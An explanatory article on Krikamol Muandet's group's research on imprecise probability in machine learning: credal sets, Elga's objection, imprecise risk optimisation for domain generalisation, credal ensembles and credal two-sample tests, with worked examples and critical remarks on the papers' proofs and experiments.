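# Krikamol Muandet's work on imprecise probability and credal sets in machine learning

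## Why might one probability distribution not be enough?

Krikamol Muandet, a machine-learning researcher, leads the Rational Intelligence Lab at the CISPA Helmholtz Center for Information Security in Saarbrücken, Germany. According to CISPA, he joined in 2022 after four years as a research group leader at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, and became tenured faculty in 2026. Part of his group's work brings imprecise probability into machine learning. Imprecise probability is a family of theories that let an event have a range of probabilities instead of a single number. The papers are joint work, and Siu Lun Chau and Anurag Singh led the two that explain the reasons for the approach.

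The practical worry behind the work is overconfidence. In an interview with Theobald (2026), *Krikamol Muandet Successfully Completes His Tenure Review*, Muandet gave the example of a skin-cancer detector trained on images from one hospital. If its developers assume that those images represent every patient, the detector may make overconfident predictions for other skin tones or for pictures from other cameras. Muandet thinks a rational system would recognise when its evidence is insufficient.

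### Learning from one distribution

In supervised learning, a program receives examples, each pairing an input X with a correct answer Y, and searches a chosen class of functions for one that predicts Y from X. A loss function ℓ measures each error. The standard theory assumes that the examples are independent and identically distributed (IID), meaning that each is drawn separately from one fixed distribution P, and that the cases the model is later used on also come from P. The best function is then the one with the lowest risk, R(f) = E_P[ℓ(f(X), Y)], which is the average loss over cases drawn from P. Since nobody knows P, the learner uses empirical risk minimisation, the dominant method in the field, which minimises the average loss on the n examples.

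*Imprecise Generalisation* (Muandet, 2025), a set of seminar slides, gives the textbook guarantee for a finite class H of functions and a loss no larger than B. With probability at least 1 − δ, the risk of the function learned from n examples exceeds that of the best function in H by less than B√((2 log(2|H|) + 2 log(1/δ))/n). Four times as many examples halve this bound. But the guarantee applies to P, the distribution the examples came from, and a hospital with different patients has some other distribution Q. Muandet calls the problem of a finite sample "data uncertainty" and the problem of a different distribution "distribution uncertainty". More data from the original hospital reduces only data uncertainty.

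The question rests on an older distinction between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from chance variation in the world, and one probability distribution can describe it. Epistemic uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge, for example about which distribution is the right one. *Epistemic Artificial Intelligence is Essential for Machine Learning Models* (Manchingal, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the two with a coin toss and a deck of cards. More information cannot remove the chance in the toss. The probability of drawing the ace of spades, however, is 1 in 52 only if the deck is complete and standard. An unfamiliar deck may have jokers, duplicates or missing cards, and every card a player sees reduces the uncertainty about what it contains.

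### Credal sets

Suppose one forecaster puts the probability of rain tomorrow at 60%, another puts it at 80%, and the listener has no reason to trust either more. Chau, Schrab and colleagues (2024) discuss a similar case in *Credal Two-Sample Tests of Epistemic Uncertainty* and conclude that the listener's belief may lie anywhere between the two figures. A credal set is a set of probability distributions that represents what an agent considers possible. It is usually closed and convex, and a convex set contains every weighted average of its members. In this example, the credal set contains every distribution that gives rain a probability between 0.6 and 0.8.

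The lower probability of an event is the smallest probability that any member of the set gives it, and the upper probability is the largest. Rain has a lower probability of 0.6 and an upper probability of 0.8. No rain has a lower probability of 0.2 and an upper probability of 0.4, because the upper probability of an event always equals one minus the lower probability of its opposite. The two lower probabilities sum to only 0.8, whereas under a single distribution the probabilities of rain and no rain always sum to 1. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) treats the missing 0.2 as the degree to which the evidence gives no information about rain.

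### The argument for sets

The argument starts from the statistician Peter Walley's point, in his 1991 book *Statistical Reasoning with Imprecise Probabilities*, that a uniform distribution expresses indifference rather than ignorance. Someone who has watched a coin land heads in about half of a hundred tosses should put the probability of heads near 1/2. Someone who knows nothing about the coin, and so has no reason to favor either side, also arrives at 1/2 despite knowing much less. A credal set can represent this difference, with {0.5} for the first person and the whole interval [0, 1] for the second.

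A uniform distribution also depends on how one describes the unknown. Suppose a quantity X lies between 1 and 2, with the probability spread evenly. Its reciprocal 1/X carries the same information and lies between 0.5 and 1, but the upper half of that range has a probability of only 1/3. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits this argument to the philosopher Jake Chandler and gives a real example of such a pair from climate science, the time that ice stays in clouds and the rate at which it falls.

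Chau and colleagues apply the point to data. A scientist wants to know the distribution of insulin levels in Germany and has samples from several hospitals. Each hospital's distribution describes the chance variation among its own patients, and none of them is the national one. If the scientist knew how representative each hospital was, a Bayesian could weight them accordingly to get a single distribution. Without that knowledge, equal weights would only express indifference between the hospitals. So Chau and colleagues keep every possible weighting, which gives all mixtures λ₁P₁ + … + λₖPₖ of the hospital distributions P₁, …, Pₖ whose weights are non-negative and sum to one. This set is the convex hull of the hospital distributions. With two hospitals, it is the line segment between their distributions.

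Using the hull also means assuming that the national distribution is some mixture of the hospitals' distributions. If every hospital is urban, and rural patients differ from urban ones, there may be no weighting that recovers the national distribution. Mixing can also destroy a property that the sources share, such as independence. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, one distribution gives each of two events a probability of 1/3, another gives each 2/3, and both treat the events as independent. An equal mixture of the two gives each event a probability of 1/2 but gives both events together 5/18, rather than the 1/4 that independence would require. In the hull's defence, using it makes no difference when an agent compares options by expected value, because, as Chau and colleagues note, two credal sets with the same hull represent the same preferences.

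If one option is preferred to another only when it has the higher expected value under every distribution in the credal set, preferences can be incomplete. Suppose a bet pays 100 euros if it rains, and its expected value ranges from 60 to 80 euros across the set. The bet is preferred to 50 euros in cash, and 90 euros in cash is preferred to the bet. But neither is preferred when the cash is 70 euros, because the bet's expected value is higher than that under some distributions and lower under others. This is not a tie, because raising the cash to 71 euros would break a tie, and here it still leaves neither option preferred.

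Singh, Chau and colleagues (2024), in *Domain Generalisation via Imprecise Learning*, state the same rule for models. Model f is at least as good as model g if and only if its expected loss is no higher under every distribution in the credal set. Suppose that f errs on 10% of patients in hospital A and 20% in hospital B, while g errs on 15% in both. A third model with error rates of 16% and 22% is worse than both. The data don't determine whether f or g is better, because f is better if hospital A should get more than half the weight and g is better if it should get less. In ordinary training, that decision is implicit in the choice of what to minimise.

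### Distributions over distributions

Instead of using a set of candidate distributions, a Bayesian could assign probabilities to the candidates. Singh and colleagues reject this option, following Walley. They argue that if probabilities imply dispositions to act, a distribution over distributions must reduce to a single distribution, so assuming such a meta-distribution in effect reintroduces the IID assumption. The criticism also applies to Muandet's own earlier work, since they list a 2013 paper of his among those that use a meta-distribution.

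The claim is correct for a single choice made by expected utility. Let μ(p) be the weight on candidate p. The expected value of a bet is the sum of μ(p)E_p(bet) over all candidates. Because expectations are linear, this equals the expected value under the averaged distribution p* = Σ μ(p)p. If the two rain forecasts have equal weights, p* gives a 70% chance of rain. The agent then values every bet on tomorrow's rain the same way as someone who is certain that the chance is 70%.

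The comparison with the IID assumption holds for a fixed model judged only by its average loss in a new environment, but it fails for a model that can learn from data there. Suppose that one of the two forecasters has the right daily probability for the whole week, and that the days are independent given that probability. A hierarchical Bayesian model, which keeps both candidates (60% and 80%) and updates their weights, gives two rainy days in a row a probability of (0.36 + 0.64)/2 = 0.50. A fixed 70% gives 0.49. After one rainy day, the hierarchical model raises the probability of rain the next day to about 71%, and a long run of rain would take it towards 80%. The fixed forecast stays at 70%. The days are therefore not independent under the hierarchical model.

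This gives Bayesians an answer to the coin example. With a uniform prior over the unknown coin's bias, a single head moves the probability of heads from 1/2 to 2/3. After fifty heads and fifty tails, one more head moves it only from 1/2 to about 0.505. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this resistance to change resiliency. *Representing credal imprecision* (2020) develops the reply into a full alternative that draws on Bayesian cognitive science and replaces sets with hierarchical models. Even Manchingal and colleagues, who favour sets and similar tools, grant that hierarchical models can represent epistemic uncertainty, but they object that these models take a lot of computation in large problems.

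A hierarchical model cannot justify a preference for the familiar coin in a one-off bet if its user maximises expected utility. The classic example of such a preference uses Daniel Ellsberg's urn, which contains 30 red marbles and 60 that are blue or yellow in unknown proportion. Many people prefer betting on red to betting on blue, but also prefer "blue or yellow" to "red or yellow". The first preference requires red to be more probable than blue and the second requires the reverse, so no single distribution fits both. Averaging many distributions doesn't help, because the result is another single distribution. A credal set in which the probability of blue ranges from 0 to 2/3 does fit both preferences, if people rank bets by their worst expected value. For a prize of 1, that value is 1/3 for red and 0 for blue, and 2/3 for "blue or yellow" and 1/3 for "red or yellow".

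Whether this counts in favour of sets depends on whether the preferences are rational. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein, who explain these preferences as a rule of thumb carried over from situations where the person offering a bet may have influenced the odds. A Bayesian could also keep μ and rank options by something other than the average, such as the result in the worst tenth of environments. The spread of μ would then matter again. This would depart from orthodox theory as much as using sets does, so the disagreement is largely about decision rules.

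### Elga's objection

The best-known attack on imprecise probability also concerns decisions. In *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, Elga (2010) objects that there is no good account of how a person with a range of probabilities ought to act. He grants that ranges look natural. If a stranger pulls a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and another tube of toothpaste out of a bag, it seems odd to hold a precise probability that more toothpaste comes next.

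An agent can be offered two bets on any proposition H, one right after the other. Bet A loses 10 dollars if H is true and wins 15 otherwise. Bet B wins 15 dollars if H is true and loses 10 otherwise. The agent knows that both bets are coming, cares only about money and will not change their opinion of H in between. Accepting both bets brings in 5 dollars whatever happens, so it is a mistake to refuse both. An agent with a single probability p for H has no reason to refuse both, because A is favourable when p is below 0.6, B is favourable when p is above 0.4, and every p meets at least one condition.

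If the agent's probability for H ranges from 10% to 80%, the expected value of A ranges from −$5 to $12.50 and that of B from −$7.50 to $10. For each bet, accepting is better under some probabilities in the set and refusing is better under others. A permissive rule therefore lets the agent refuse A and then B, forgoing the certain $5 gain from accepting both.

Elga considers several rules that might prevent this. The agent could bet using the midpoint of the range, 45%, but would then have to value a ticket worth 100 dollars if H is true at exactly 45 dollars, which is the kind of precision the range was meant to avoid. The agent could narrow the range after refusing A, but refusing a bet is no evidence about H. Another rule has the agent plan to accept B after refusing A, and a last one counts refusing both bets as irrational but allows each refusal on its own. Elga replies to both that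 the choice about B has the same monetary consequences whether or not A came before it, so someone who cares only about money has no reason to treat the two situations differently.

Elga has since withdrawn part of this argument. In *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp* (2012), he accepts that his criticism does not apply to the rule of maximising minimum expected utility, which Sahlin and Weirich defend in *Unsharp sharpness*. This is the same worst-case ranking that fits Ellsberg's urn. An agent who follows the rule and looks ahead sees that after accepting A it will be best to accept B too, since together they guarantee 5 dollars and A alone has a worst expected value of −5. After refusing A, the agent would refuse B as well and end with nothing, so the agent accepts A. However, Elga points out that the rule sometimes requires people to pay to avoid relevant information.

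Other replies dispute the premises. Bradley and Steele (2014), in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, argue that Elga's assumptions about sequences of choices are too strong and that an agent with imprecise probabilities can choose reasonably without them. Roberts (2013), in *Fuzzy Credence as Vague Credence*, avoids the conclusion by treating imprecise belief as a case of vagueness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that a shortage of good decision rules would not show that sets of probabilities describe belief badly. That may satisfy a philosopher of belief, but a model's user still has to act on it. When Singh and colleagues train models for an unknown future use, they leave the choice of rule to the user, who then has to answer Elga's question.

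### When more evidence widens the set

Sets can also prevent learning. If an agent starts from complete ignorance about a hypothesis, with the interval [0, 1], then any evidence short of proof leaves the interval unchanged, because for every value in it, some prior in the set ends up there after updating. Philosophers call this belief inertia. Walley accepted it and regarded complete ignorance as a trivial state of little practical use. It still weakens the coin example, because nobody can learn from the set that represents total ignorance so well. In the thesis *Imprecise Probability in Epistemology*, which Chau and colleagues cite in support of the hull, Elkin (2017) likewise finds that sets suit disagreement and complete ignorance but have shortcomings in inductive reasoning.

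A hull of actual data sources usually starts from something narrower than complete ignorance, but Chau and colleagues acknowledge that adding sources can never shrink it. A new source inside the hull leaves it unchanged, and one outside makes it larger. A third forecaster who puts rain at 70% leaves the range at 60% to 80%, while one who puts it at 10% stretches the range to 10% to 80%. No further forecaster can narrow it again, even if ninety-eight of them agree on 70%. Larger samples from each hospital improve the estimates of the hospitals' distributions but do not bring those distributions closer together. This makes the hull an awkward measure of epistemic uncertainty, which information should reduce.

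As a remedy, Chau and colleagues recommend that practitioners judge the quality of their sources and screen out outliers. They suggest one-class support measure machines, a method Muandet developed with Bernhard Schölkopf for detecting anomalies among whole distributions, and they advise caution about sources with very few samples. The advice is sensible, but it is in tension with the argument for the hull, which assumes there is no basis for ranking the sources. Removing a source gives it a weight of zero in every member of the set. An analyst with grounds for doing that may also have grounds for a milder step, such as capping the weight of a doubtful hospital, which would give a smaller set than the hull. Chau and colleagues expect credal sets to make conclusions more objective because the analyst no longer picks the weights, but the analyst still picks the sources, and including a single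 source can determine how wide the set is.

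## How can a model be trained when its future use is unknown?

Singh and colleagues build a model that its user can adjust, so that the user, rather than the people who train it, decides which errors matter most. Their proposal concerns domain generalisation, which means learning from several environments, or domains, to predict well in one with no training data. Muandet had worked on this problem a decade earlier.

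### Learning from several environments

Muandet, Balduzzi and Schölkopf (2013), in *Domain Generalization via Invariant Feature Representation*, begin with the problem of classifying blood cells. An expert labels cells from several patients, and a classifier trained on them should then label a new patient's cells. The mix of cells differs greatly between patients, but a cell's chemical properties indicate its type in much the same way for everyone. Domain adaptation, the usual approach at the time, adjusts the classifier to each new patient, which is slow. The goal of domain generalisation is a single classifier that needs no retraining.

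Their method, Domain-Invariant Component Analysis (DICA), searches for features that have a similar distribution in every patient and still carry the information needed to predict the label. It uses a kernel, a measure of similarity between data points, to represent each patient's distribution as a point in a space of functions. The "distributional variance" is the mean squared distance of these points from their average, and with a suitable kernel it is zero only when all the distributions are identical. DICA picks the features that preserve the most information about the label relative to this variance and to their own complexity. Muandet and colleagues prove an upper bound on the gap between training error and error on new domains, and this bound grows with the variance.

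DICA's gains on real data were small. With ten patients for training, twenty for testing and 1,000 cells from each patient, it raised the accuracy of a standard classifier from 93.6% to 94.2%. In a second test, on predicting the severity of Parkinson's disease from voice recordings, DICA had the lowest error, but the differences between methods were not statistically significant. DICA also needs the relation between inputs and labels to stay stable or change smoothly across domains. Its theory assumes that the domains are drawn from one distribution over domains, an assumption that Singh and colleagues later rejected.

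### The learner and the operator

After finding its features, the 2013 method minimises the average error across domains. Other methods minimise the error in the worst domain, or something in between. Singh and colleagues call all of these methods precise learning, because the learner (whoever trains the model) fixes one notion of good performance in advance. Even minimising the worst-case error commits the learner to one particular distribution, according to a blog post on the project, *Imprecise Learning* (2024).

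Singh and colleagues give the example of an engineer who has data from hospitals across Europe and is building a model for medical software. The engineer doesn't know whether doctors will use it in Europe or elsewhere. A doctor, here the operator, may know the local patients well enough to accept good average performance, or may want protection against the worst case. Consulting every future operator is expensive and sometimes impossible. Operators can also disagree, and an operator's beliefs can change after the model is trained. Singh and colleagues call the learner's ignorance of the deployment environment "generalisation uncertainty".

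Suppose that the engineer has two candidate models and knows their risks in four hospitals.

| | Hospital 1 | Hospital 2 | Hospital 3 | Hospital 4 | Average | Mean of worst half | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.60 |
| Model B | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.375 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

A is better on average, but B is better in the worst half and the worst case. Each of the last three columns uses a different aggregation rule, which turns several risks into one number. An engineer who ships only A has chosen between A and B for every doctor who uses the software.

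### Conditional value-at-risk

Singh and colleagues connect these rules through conditional value-at-risk (CVaR), a measure from finance that averages the risks in the worst tail of their distribution. A number λ between 0 and 1 determines how much of the distribution the tail leaves out. At λ = 0 the tail contains every hospital, so CVaR is the overall average, and as λ approaches 1, only the worst hospital remains. The operator's λ therefore expresses how risk-averse the operator is.

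Muandet's 2025 slides define CVaR as the mean of the risks strictly above the λ-quantile. At λ = 0.5 the quantile is 0.20 for A and 0.35 for B, which gives the worst-half values in the table, 0.45 and 0.40. The formula in the 2024 paper uses "greater than or equal to", so it also counts the hospitals at the quantile. This gives 0.367 for A and 0.375 for B, which reverses the ranking. The "or equal to" is probably a misprint, since the strict inequality gives the usual tail average.

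When the tail does not contain a whole number of hospitals, the usual definition counts a fraction of one hospital. At λ = 1/3, for instance, the tail is the worst two-thirds of hospitals, and both models have a CVaR of 0.3875. Operators with a λ below 1/3 should prefer A, and those with a λ above 1/3 should prefer B.

A more general design would let the operator give each hospital its own weight. Singh and colleagues reject it because such weights are hard to interpret and because operators might put too much weight on hospitals where prediction is easy. But a doctor may know which hospital's patients most resemble their own, and cannot express that knowledge through λ. A third model with A's risks in reverse order (0.60, 0.30, 0.20 and 0.10) would have the same CVaR as A at every λ, yet a doctor whose patients resemble those of hospital 4 would face a risk of 0.10 with this model and 0.60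 with A. Giving hospital 4 more weight would then reflect knowledge of the patients rather than an attitude to risk.

### One model for every risk level

Singh and colleagues train a single model h(x, λ) that takes the risk level λ as a second input, instead of training a separate model for each λ. In their neural networks, λ changes the weights or the signals inside the network. The doctor sets λ when using the model, and the predictions change without retraining.

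Training now has a continuum of objectives, one for each λ, and a network of limited size may not be able to minimize them all at once. Singh and colleagues aim for C-Pareto optimality, which extends Pareto optimality to a continuum of objectives. One model dominates another if its aggregated risk is no higher at any λ and lower at at least one. For instance, neither A nor B dominates the other. A model is C-Pareto optimal if no other model dominates it.

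The obvious way to train such a model is to choose a distribution Q over λ and minimise the average aggregated risk under Q. In theory, the choice of Q hardly matters if the class contains a model that is optimal at every λ. No model can beat that one at any λ, so any model that minimises the average must match it wherever Q has positive density. Any Q that covers the whole range therefore leads to optimal predictions at every risk level. But if the network is too small to be optimal everywhere, or if data or training time is limited, an improvement at one λ can make another worse, and Q then determines which operators benefit. Singh and colleagues do not want the learner to decide who benefits, and by Walley's argument about uniform distributions, a learner who chose a uniform Q would still be deciding.

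### Imprecise Risk Optimisation

Their algorithm, Imprecise Risk Optimisation (IRO), chooses Q again at every training step. It draws several values of λ from a candidate Q, computes the model's risk in each environment at each value, and uses CVaR to combine the risks for each λ. It then computes the gradient of each combined risk, which is the direction in which changing the model's parameters would raise that risk fastest. IRO adjusts Q until the average of these gradients is as short as possible. Finally, it draws new values of λ from the chosen Q, averages their gradients and moves the parameters a small step in the opposite direction. It repeats these steps until the average gradient is close to zero.

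For example, if two objectives have gradients (1, 0) and (0, 1), their weighted averages are (w, 1 − w), and the shortest is (0.5, 0.5). Its inner product with each gradient is 0.5, which is positive, so a small step in the direction opposite to (0.5, 0.5) lowers both objectives.

Equal weights work here but can fail when the gradients conflict. For (1, 0) and (−3, 1), the equal average is (−1, 0.5), and a step against it raises the first objective. The shortest weighted average is (1/17, 4/17). Its inner product with each gradient is 1/17, so a small step against it lowers both objectives. In general, the shortest average's inner product with every gradient is at least its own squared length. Unless that length is zero, a small enough step against it improves every objective, which Singh and colleagues call a C-Pareto improvement. If the length is zero, as with (1, 0) and (−1, 0), no small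 step improves both.

The theorem allows Q to be any distribution over λ, but the implementation searches only the two-parameter Beta distributions and estimates the gradients from samples. The proof needs mixtures of distributions, and a mixture of two Beta distributions is generally not a Beta distribution, so improvement at every λ is no longer guaranteed. The learner also still has some influence under IRO, because there are usually many C-Pareto optimal models and the one that training reaches depends partly on the starting parameters.

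### The guarantee for the operator

Singh and colleagues also bound the operator's excess risk, meaning how far the model's aggregated risk at the operator's λ can lie above the best possible value. The loss is at most M, each environment supplies n examples, and the learner minimises the average aggregated risk over m values of λ drawn from a fixed Q. With probability at least 1 − δ, the excess risk is at most

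2M[√(log(6/η)/(2n)) + √(log(6/η)/(2m(1 − q)(1 − qᵐ)))], where η = (δ − qᵐ)/(1 − qᵐ).

The constant q lies between 0 and 1 and is closer to 1 when Q rarely produces values near the operator's λ. The bound holds only for a failure probability δ above qᵐ, so if q is 0.9, a δ of 5% requires at least 29 sampled values of λ. The first term shrinks with more data and the second with more values of λ, so in principle the learner can serve an operator whose preference is unknown.

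However, the bound requires a linear aggregation rule, and CVaR is not linear except at λ = 0. Suppose one model has risks of 0 and 1 in two hospitals and another has 1 and 0. CVaR over the worst half is 1 for each model. Averaging the two sets of risks gives 0.5 in both hospitals, so CVaR is 0.5, whereas linearity would require 1. The proof in the appendix uses linearity to show that the aggregated risk on the sample is an unbiased estimate of the true one, and it has no separate argument for CVaR. The proof also takes an inequality that holds for one fixed model and applies it to all models in the class at once, which normally adds a term for the size of the class.

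The first gap can probably be closed. CVaR never changes by more than the largest change in any single hospital's risk, so one could bound the estimation error in each hospital separately. This would loosen the overall bound modestly, and by more as the number of hospitals grows. Even then, the bound would cover only combinations of the training environments, not a new hospital unlike all of them.

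### Experiments

Singh and colleagues measured maximum regret in three experiments. In the first two, they compared a model's aggregated risk at each value of the operator's λ with that of a model trained for exactly that λ, and took the largest excess as the maximum regret. The models tested included some trained for one fixed goal and an adjustable model trained with a uniform Q.

| Maximum regret | Average-case training | Worst-case training | Adjustable model, uniform Q | IRO |
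|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic data, first comparison | 6.18 | 2.01 | – | 0.87 |
| Synthetic data, second comparison | – | – | 0.94 | 0.56 |
| Bike rentals | 4.81 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.42 |
| Coloured digits (percentage points) | 72.7 | 46.9 | 31.7 | 29.7 |

The synthetic data came from 250 training and 250 test environments with 100 examples each. In some environments Y rises with X, with a slope between 1 and 1.1, and in the others it falls equally steeply, so no single line suits both groups. IRO performed close to the specially trained models at most risk levels, but the adjustable model with a uniform Q did better at the highest levels.

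Singh and colleagues divided the bike-rental data, which contain 17,379 hourly records, by season and year. They trained on the four seasons of the first year and tested on those of the second. At high risk levels, IRO beat the models trained for those levels. Their explanation is that CVaR at a high λ excludes the data from easier environments, whereas a model trained for all values of λ can still learn from them. IRO's lead over the uniform Q is about two standard errors from five runs, so it is weaker evidence than the comparison with average-case training.

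For the third experiment they used handwritten digits in two colours. The model has to tell the digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9. Shape predicts the label correctly 75% of the time in every environment, while the meaning of colour changes, and the share of red images with a positive label ranges from 0% to 100%. In seven of the ten training environments this share was at most 14%. Here regret is the largest gap in accuracy, over eleven test environments, to a classifier trained for that environment alone. The best method that relies on stable features such as shape had a regret of 31.5 points, against 29.7 for IRO and 72.7 for ordinary training. (The accuracies in the same table imply 71.7 for ordinary training.)

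The maximum understates the benefit of adjustment. Where red always means a negative label, IRO reached 95.8%, compared with 72.7% for the best stable-feature method. But IRO's results depend on the operator choosing λ well. Singh and colleagues set λ to 0 for environments like the majority of the training data and close to 1 for the others, while each fixed method used the same classifier everywhere. The adjustable model with a uniform Q is a fairer comparison, and IRO's regret is 2 points lower.

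IRO also depends on training data that includes some unusual environments. In the standard version of the digit test, 10% and 20% of red images have a positive label in the two training environments, compared with 90% in the test environment. No mixture of the training environments is close to the test environment, and IRO reached only 28.4% accuracy, about the same as ordinary training. Penalizing differences in risk between environments raised this to 71.4%, but the penalty adds an assumption about which patterns will hold in new environments.

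### What the operator has to supply

Operators may not know their own λ, which is the first of two limitations that Singh and colleagues list. When asked, operators might give a range of plausible values or a distribution over λ instead of one number. For the digits, Singh and colleagues suggest a low λ when the new environment should resemble most of the training data and a high one otherwise, but they concede that the link between a particular environment and a risk level remains unclear. A doctor, for example, has to judge both how unusual the local patients are and how bad an error would be, then express both judgements in one number.

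The second limitation is the amount of computation, which grows in proportion to the number of λ values sampled at each step. The error in the estimated gradient shrinks only with the square root of that number, so halving the error takes four times as many samples. An engineer whose operators need only two or three risk levels might do better to train a separate model for each level and publish each model's risk at every hospital. Doctors could then also choose a model by its risk at the hospital most like their own.

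### Bounds and ensembles built on credal sets

Caprio, Sultana and colleagues (2024), in *Credal Learning Theory*, use credal sets to obtain guarantees instead of adjustable models. They build the credal set from several training sets and assume that it contains the distribution of a new environment. Their learner also trains on examples from that environment, which Singh and colleagues' learner does not have.

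If some model in a finite class H makes no errors under P, classical theory says that the learned model's error rate is at most (log|H| + log(1/δ))/n with probability at least 1 − δ. Caprio and colleagues prove a tighter bound, which replaces |H| with roughly the number of models that make errors under at least one extreme distribution (a corner of the credal set). The bound is much tighter only if most models in the class make no errors at any corner, which will seldom be true. A second result covers a model trained under one member of the set and used under another. Its bound adds the set's diameter, the largest difference between the probabilities that two members give to the same event. If that difference is 0.3, the bound rises by 30 percentage points, and more data from the first environment cannot reduce that increase. The results apply only to losses that count right and wrong answers,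 and Caprio and colleagues leave a guarantee that P lies in the set to future work.

*Learning Credal Ensembles via Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Wang, Faza and colleagues, 2026) introduces CreDRO, which uses disagreement among the models in an ensemble to detect uncertainty. Chau is an author of both this paper and the one on imprecise learning. CreDRO trains each model on a different share of every batch, from the hardest half of the examples to all of them. This applies CVaR to single examples instead of whole environments. For a new input, the lowest and highest probabilities that the models give to each class define a credal set, and a wide set indicates high epistemic uncertainty. The operator does not have to choose a λ but must decide what to do when the models disagree.

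Wang and colleagues tested whether this uncertainty could separate familiar images from unfamiliar ones. When a network trained on photographs of objects and animals also received pictures of house numbers, CreDRO gave a random house number picture higher uncertainty than a random familiar image 97.4% of the time, compared with 94.8% for an ordinary ensemble. They also trained on tissue images from three hospitals and tested on images from two others with different scanners. After they set aside the images with the most uncertain predictions, CreDRO was more accurate on the rest than the two methods they compared it with. *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* (2026) uses CreDRO as a baseline.

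It is less clear that the members disagree because they prepare for different environments. In a test with five members, Wang and colleagues narrowed the range so that every member trained on at least 90% of each batch. The score on house numbers fell only from 96.6% to 96.1%, and the score on another set of foreign images did not change. They take this to show that the method is robust to the choice of range, but it also means that mild simulated shifts work nearly as well as severe ones.

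### Fine-tuning and language models

In his 2025 slides, Muandet suggests that the separation of learner and operator extends beyond hospitals to large models that one party pre-trains and another fine-tunes, and to the alignment of language models, which means training them to behave as people want. He also points to the principal-agent model from economics, in which one party acts for another whose information or interests differ. He offers these as suggestions for future research, and the slides give no method or results for them. To apply IRO to language models, a developer would need a measurable loss for each group of users and a rule for combining the losses, and people who disagree about what a good answer is may also disagree about that rule.

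## How can data show whether two sets of probabilities agree?

A scientist who wants to know whether insulin levels differ between two countries would normally run a two-sample test, which checks whether two samples came from the same distribution. Chau and colleagues instead build a credal set for each country from its hospitals' distributions, as in their German example, and test how the two sets are related.

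### What an ordinary test assumes

A two-sample test starts from the null hypothesis that the two distributions are identical. It rejects this hypothesis if the samples differ by more than chance would usually produce. At the 5% level, a valid test rejects a true null hypothesis, which is a false positive, at most 5% of the time. The test's power is its probability of rejecting a false null hypothesis.

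Suppose each country has rural hospitals, where 30% of patients have high insulin, and urban ones, where 50% do. Researchers recruit 900 rural and 100 urban patients in one country, and 100 rural and 900 urban patients in the other. The pooled rates are 32% and 48%, so an ordinary test will almost certainly report a difference. But the two countries may be identical, because the recruitment alone explains the gap. If the right weights for rural and urban patients are unknown, each country's credal set contains every rate from 30% to 50%.

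### Four null hypotheses

Chau and colleagues define four null hypotheses. Specification means that a single distribution belongs to a credal set. Inclusion means that one credal set lies inside another, and equality means that the two sets are the same. Plausibility means that they share at least one distribution.

For a yes-or-no outcome, a credal set is an interval of probabilities. If the second country's interval is [0.2, 0.6], the specification hypothesis holds if the single probability is 0.4 and fails if it is 0.8. The other three hypotheses depend on the first country's interval.

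| First country | Inclusion in [0.2, 0.6] | Equality | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| [0.2, 0.6] | true | true | true |
| [0.3, 0.5] | true | false | true |
| [0.5, 0.9] | false | false | true |
| [0.7, 0.9] | false | false | false |

Rejecting specification is evidence that no weighting of the second country's hospitals reproduces the distribution being tested. Rejecting inclusion indicates that at least one hospital in the first country has a distribution outside the second country's set. Rejecting equality indicates that at least one hospital in either country has a distribution outside the other country's set, though the sets may still overlap. Rejecting plausibility is the strongest result, since it indicates that no weighting of one country's hospitals matches any weighting of the other's.

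Only a rejection of plausibility answers the scientist's original question, and only if each national distribution lies in its country's set. Two countries with the same interval, 30% to 50%, can have national rates of 32% and 48%, and countries with different intervals can have the same national rate. *Two-Sample Test for Laws of Random Probabilities via Optimal Transport* (2026) treats the distributions themselves as random draws and tests a different hypothesis, that both groups of draws follow the same law. Such a test could distinguish a country with mostly rural hospitals from one with mostly urban hospitals, even when their credal sets are equal. But the hospitals would have to be a random sample, which Chau and colleagues do not assume.

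If a test fails to reject one of the four hypotheses, that is weak evidence that the hypothesis is true, since the samples may be too small to reveal a difference. Plausibility also holds easily when the sets are wide, and a single unusual hospital can be enough to make them overlap.

A scientist who wants positive evidence of agreement needs an equivalence test. Its null hypothesis is that two distributions differ by more than a chosen tolerance, so rejecting it is evidence that they are close. *Data Fusion with Distributional Equivalence Test-then-pool* (2026) uses such a test to decide whether to pool two data sources. None of the four credal tests is an equivalence test for credal sets.

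On a poster about the work, Chau and colleagues suggest a use for each test. The specification test could check whether a distribution is a mixture of known ones, and the inclusion test could compare how uncertain two parties are. The equality test could be used to study treatment effects when the data are ambiguous, and the plausibility test could serve as a two-sample test that is robust to the choice of weights.

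### Measuring the distance between sets

The tests use the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a distance between two distributions that can be estimated from samples. According to *Regularization vs. Convolution in Kernel-Based Hypothesis Testing* (2026), MMD tests have become a method of choice over the last decade for comparing distributions without assuming their shape. The calculation uses a kernel k, the same kind of similarity measure as in DICA. If X and X′ are independent draws from P, and Y and Y′ are independent draws from Q, then

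MMD²(P, Q) = E[k(X, X′)] + E[k(Y, Y′)] − 2E[k(X, Y)].

The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares the average similarity within each of two distributions, P and Q, with the average similarity between them, where a kernel k measures similarity. Equivalently, it is the largest difference between the two distributions' expectations over a class of functions determined by the kernel. With a "characteristic" kernel, the MMD is zero only when P and Q are identical. For a yes-or-no outcome, k can equal 1 when two answers match and 0 otherwise. If the probabilities of "yes" are p and q, the squared MMD is 2(p − q)².

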